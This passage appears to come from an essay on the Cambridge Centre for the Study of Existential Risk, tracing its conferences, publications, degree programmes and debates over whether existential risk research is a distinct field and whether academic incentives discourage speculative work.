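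In 2018 the centre invited about eighty people to discuss the difficulties of studying catastrophic risk: how to evaluate the research's impact, what counts as evidence, how wide the scope should be and how to communicate the results. IIASA's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR) 2018* (2018), a notice from an Austrian research institute that sent a risk specialist, gave the final goal as exploring how to establish "a new interdisciplinary sub-field". One guest wrote in a blog post, *Outside Jesus College, Cambridge, April 2018* (2018), that the event was reassuring despite its morbid topic because the discussion was open and analytical.

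CSER held its 2020 conference despite Covid-19, moving it online from 16 to 19 November. Attendance was by invitation only, but the centre later posted videos of the sessions. CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2020* (2020) lists seven sessions, on subjects such as global justice, natural disasters and whether it matters who does scientific research. None was devoted to pandemics, perhaps because the organisers had built the event around a book from 2003, although one speaker came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

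The 2022 conference included a panel on Covid-19, alongside AIDS and the Fukushima accident. Among the speakers were a specialist in AIDS policy, the former cabinet minister Oliver Letwin and a colonel in the Swedish marines who studied long-term trends for the British Ministry of Defence. The first day had a three-part icebreaker called "Humour and Existential Risk".

Disaster agencies became more prominent at CSER's conferences over time. A speaker from UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, gave a keynote in 2022. In 2024, UNDRR's former head, Mami Mizutori, gave the main lecture, and a UNDRR official helped to chair the session on resilience. A representative of the African Union's development agency helped to chair the session on governance. One of the three questions CSER set for that session was how international rules could support "a more just and equal world", whereas the 2016 conference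 had
 covered AI, the environment and bioengineering.

More of the speakers also came from outside the centre. In 2022, leaving aside the seven-minute "lightning talks", half of the 24 speakers were the centre's staff, its affiliates or its co-founder Rees. In 2024, people listed under the centre gave only two of the 25 talks in the main sessions. This is partly because the 2022 conference was meant to present the results of the centre's Science of Global Risk project. The centre also kept a good deal of control in 2024, since its people helped to chair every session and sat on every panel. But with outsiders giving most of the talks, the 2024 conference looked more like a meeting of an academic field than a presentation of the centre's own work.

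The speakers in 2016 already included the Royal Society's director of science policy, and the 2024 conference still had talks on terrorism and on food after a nuclear winter, so the programmes do not show a simple shift from studying risks to governing them. The place of AI changed more clearly. It took up a third of the first conference, but only two of the 25 talks in 2024 had AI in their titles. Cambridge's Leverhulme centre had by then taken over much of that work. Eight of the 30 posters on the 2024 programme also mentioned AI in their titles, so participants were more interested in it than the list of talks suggests.

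AI was due to return as one of the four main subjects in 2026. According to *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from the Cambridge data science centre C2D3, the conference would focus on governance and include a session on geopolitics and nuclear weapons. None of the five earlier programmes had a main session on nuclear weapons, and the change is presumably due in part to Amadae, who works on them.

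The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026* (2026) offered tickets for £120, or £60 for students, and a few bursaries for people who could not afford to come. Selling tickets slightly addresses Cremer and Kemp's complaint that too few people shape the field. People may speak more frankly at a private meeting, but its organisers choose who attends and therefore who can disagree with them there.

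### A field or a way of looking at things

In 2018 the journal *Futures* published a special issue with fourteen papers on catastrophic and existential risk, many of them first presented at the 2016 conference. The issue included the centre's classification of risks and the paper on boring apocalypses. Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science who was then a postdoctoral researcher at the centre, edited it, according to the announcement *CSER Special Issue*.

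The other papers covered subjects ranging from ecosystems to the misuse of biological research. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza were most worried by how little anyone knows about how stresses on nature reinforce one another. They complained that films about environmental disaster nearly always blame a greedy company or a flawed society and never ignorance, so audiences learn to look for danger in the wrong places. Jo Husbands wanted scientists to treat the possible misuse of biological research as part of their ordinary professional responsibility, much as they treat plagiarism, instead of leaving it to lawyers or ignoring it.

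John Halstead asked whether research on cooling the planet with particles would make an existential catastrophe more or less likely. He applied the philosopher Hilary Greaves's idea of "complex cluelessness", in which there are plausible arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Research might reveal that the method is too dangerous to use, for instance, or it might tempt governments to rely on the method and neglect their emissions. Someone who knows nothing about a coin can reasonably treat heads and tails as equally likely, but the arguments about cooling do not cancel out so neatly.

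These papers do not obviously belong to one field. The issue also includes a study of how well Korean cities cope with climate change, which could have appeared in a journal of urban planning. In their introduction to the issue, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that it may be difficult to set strict limits on existential risk as a field, and suggested that existential risk could also be a framework for examining other things, such as a new technology or a system of government.

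Existential risk needs its own departments and doctorates if it is a field, but if it is mainly a way of looking at problems, it might do more good taught within engineering, medicine and law. Trainee engineers, for example, would learn to ask what happens when every power station fails at once. Teaching it this way would reach many more people, but a lecture in another course is easy to drop when the timetable fills up, and it produces no specialists whose job is to compare threats such as viruses and wars. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted both approaches, but the centre has mostly built the institutions of a field.

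Five other groups concerned with existential risk had started between 2011 and 2016, in places including Kyoto and Freiburg. Universities in Copenhagen and Gothenburg, as well as Warwick and Harvard, had begun courses or workshops that covered the subject. These groups were small, but a field spread across several institutions is less exposed to the decisions of one university.

### Textbooks and the field's own history

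*The Era of Global Risk* (2023) is an introductory textbook, and *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024) collects research papers. Textbooks help make a field by giving students in different places the same starting ideas. In a settled science they mostly contain what experts agree on, but existential risk researchers still disagree about what "existential" means, and the anthology reprints Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field's main tradition. Such disagreement need not be a weakness, since philosophy students also learn their subject through its disputes. CSER still called existential risk studies an "emerging field" when it advertised the anthology at the 2024 conference, twelve years after the centre was founded.

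In 2020, SJ Beard of the centre and the philosopher Émile Torres published a history of the study of existential risk, dividing it into successive waves. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and his hopes for a future transformed by technology. In the second wave, effective altruists brought money, recruits and an interest in doing the most good, and the hopes for a posthuman future became less prominent. Later researchers have wanted a wider range of methods and moral views.

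This is a useful outline, but the waves overlap considerably. Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003 without sharing much of Bostrom's philosophy, and Bostrom's ideas remained influential long after the second wave began. The pluralism of the latest wave is also close to what many at the centre believe, so there is some risk that a Cambridge author will present the field's history as progress towards the centre's own views. The 2024 conference also had a panel on the field's recent history. One of the panel's three speakers was Anders Sandberg, formerly of FHI, who had moved to an institute in Stockholm.

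Estimates of the field's size depend mostly on the search terms used. In 2013 Bostrom compared the number of academic papers on dung beetles in the Scopus database, about 900, with the number on human extinction, fewer than 50. The comparison makes a point about priorities, but it is a poor measure of the field because a paper on nuclear winter or vaccine stockpiles may never use the words "human extinction". Using much broader search terms, the centre's TERRA project had found over 10,000 publications to check by 2018, although many of them turned out to be irrelevant.

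### A master's degree and a doctorate

The centre's MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a one-year master's degree, took its first students in 2025. Feder reports that about 30 students came from 14 countries and had studied subjects including mathematics, philosophy, medicine and politics. The degree is meant to train future leaders who can analyse these risks and help to reduce them. After graduating in July 2026, the students were moving into jobs in finance, the civil service, think tanks and elsewhere.

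Those jobs could give the centre the influence it wants. A civil servant who has spent a year thinking about power cuts and pandemics may one day write an emergency plan for either, and an investor may notice that too many suppliers depend on the same port. It will take years to find out whether this happens, and the course's contribution will be hard to measure because people who choose such a degree probably cared about the subject already.

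Some graduates leave for finance, but the field needs others to earn doctorates and become its next lecturers. The centre plans to admit its first PhD students in autumn 2027, and Amadae says some of the first master's students are interested.

A doctorate usually takes three or four years, so these students would finish in 2030 or 2031. Unless Cambridge renews or replaces the centre's fixed-term posts, some could lose the researchers who know their work best before they finish. The new endowed chair should help, but one professor cannot supervise all the students.

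At Chicago, Daniel Holz's Existential Risk Laboratory has started with younger students. It teaches an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" and runs a ten-week summer research fellowship, which more than 100 students from around the world have attended since 2022. Their projects have included work on testing wastewater for pandemics and on deception by AI agents. Holz told Feder that his ultimate goal is "to create a new discipline", and the laboratory plans to offer a degree eventually. Cambridge is well ahead in formal teaching, but Chicago may reach students before they choose a career.

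### Careful careers and speculative questions

Becoming a respectable field may also make the work worse. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, which was forthcoming when the special issue appeared, Adrian Currie worried that academic life rewards cautious work, while the study of existential risk requires speculation. There is little data on unprecedented events, so a researcher who sticks to well-tested questions may never reach the most important ones.

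Suppose that a hypothetical field has twenty researchers, each with a three-year contract and a choice of two projects. The safe project will almost certainly produce a few decent papers. The speculative one has a 10 per cent chance of revealing an important danger that everyone has missed, and otherwise produces nothing. If all twenty chose speculative projects on different questions, and their chances were independent, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.9²⁰). The field would benefit greatly, but each researcher would have a 90 per cent chance of applying for the next job with nothing to show, so nearly all of them would sensibly choose the safe project.

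Scientists' ordinary standards have the same effect. Claire Craig, who wrote about the British government's handling of risk in the special issue, observed that politicians fear failing to act when they should have, while scientists may be more afraid of reporting a finding that does not hold up. That caution is right for most science, but when a danger could kill everyone, saying nothing until the evidence is solid may be a worse mistake than raising a false alarm.

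The special issue partly counters Currie's argument, because it published a good deal of adventurous work. David Denkenberger and Robert Blair, for example, assessed ways to prevent or weaken a supervolcanic eruption, many of them untested. Such work can therefore pass peer review. But Currie edited the issue, and authors cannot count on having an editor who already worries about the shortage of speculative papers.

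Other contributors thought the field already had too much speculation about general AI. Christine Aicardi and colleagues, who studied the ethics of a large European brain research project, called the growing talk of it "somewhat premature" and thought it distracted people from the problems caused by the narrower AI systems then spreading. Their concern about those systems was reasonable, but their view of the timing now looks mistaken. By September 2026 the American and Chinese governments were arranging talks about superintelligence, and they could draw on research that had to start when the subject still looked premature.

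Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that attention to one kind of risk need not come at the expense of another. This is true of ideas but less true of hiring, because a centre with money for one more researcher has to choose between someone who studies current software and someone who studies machines that do not yet exist.

A better objection to rewarding speculation is that nobody can easily tell when it is wrong. Beard, Rowe and Fox found that researchers kept repeating poor estimates of extinction risk when better ones were available, and a field that rewarded daring could end up with many more poor estimates. The remedy is probably to allow a wide range of questions but require rigorous methods for answering them. Denkenberger and Blair's subject sounds far-fetched, but they reviewed the possible interventions systematically, and a volcanologist could check their reasoning.

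Huw Price wanted from the beginning to make existential risk academically respectable, and subjects usually become respectable through conferences, journals and degrees. Academics also learn from these which ideas their colleagues consider silly, and may avoid those ideas as a result. Permanent posts would ease this conflict, since a professor whose salary does not depend on the next paper can risk a few failures. Most of the researchers on short contracts, who do much of the centre's work, cannot take that risk.
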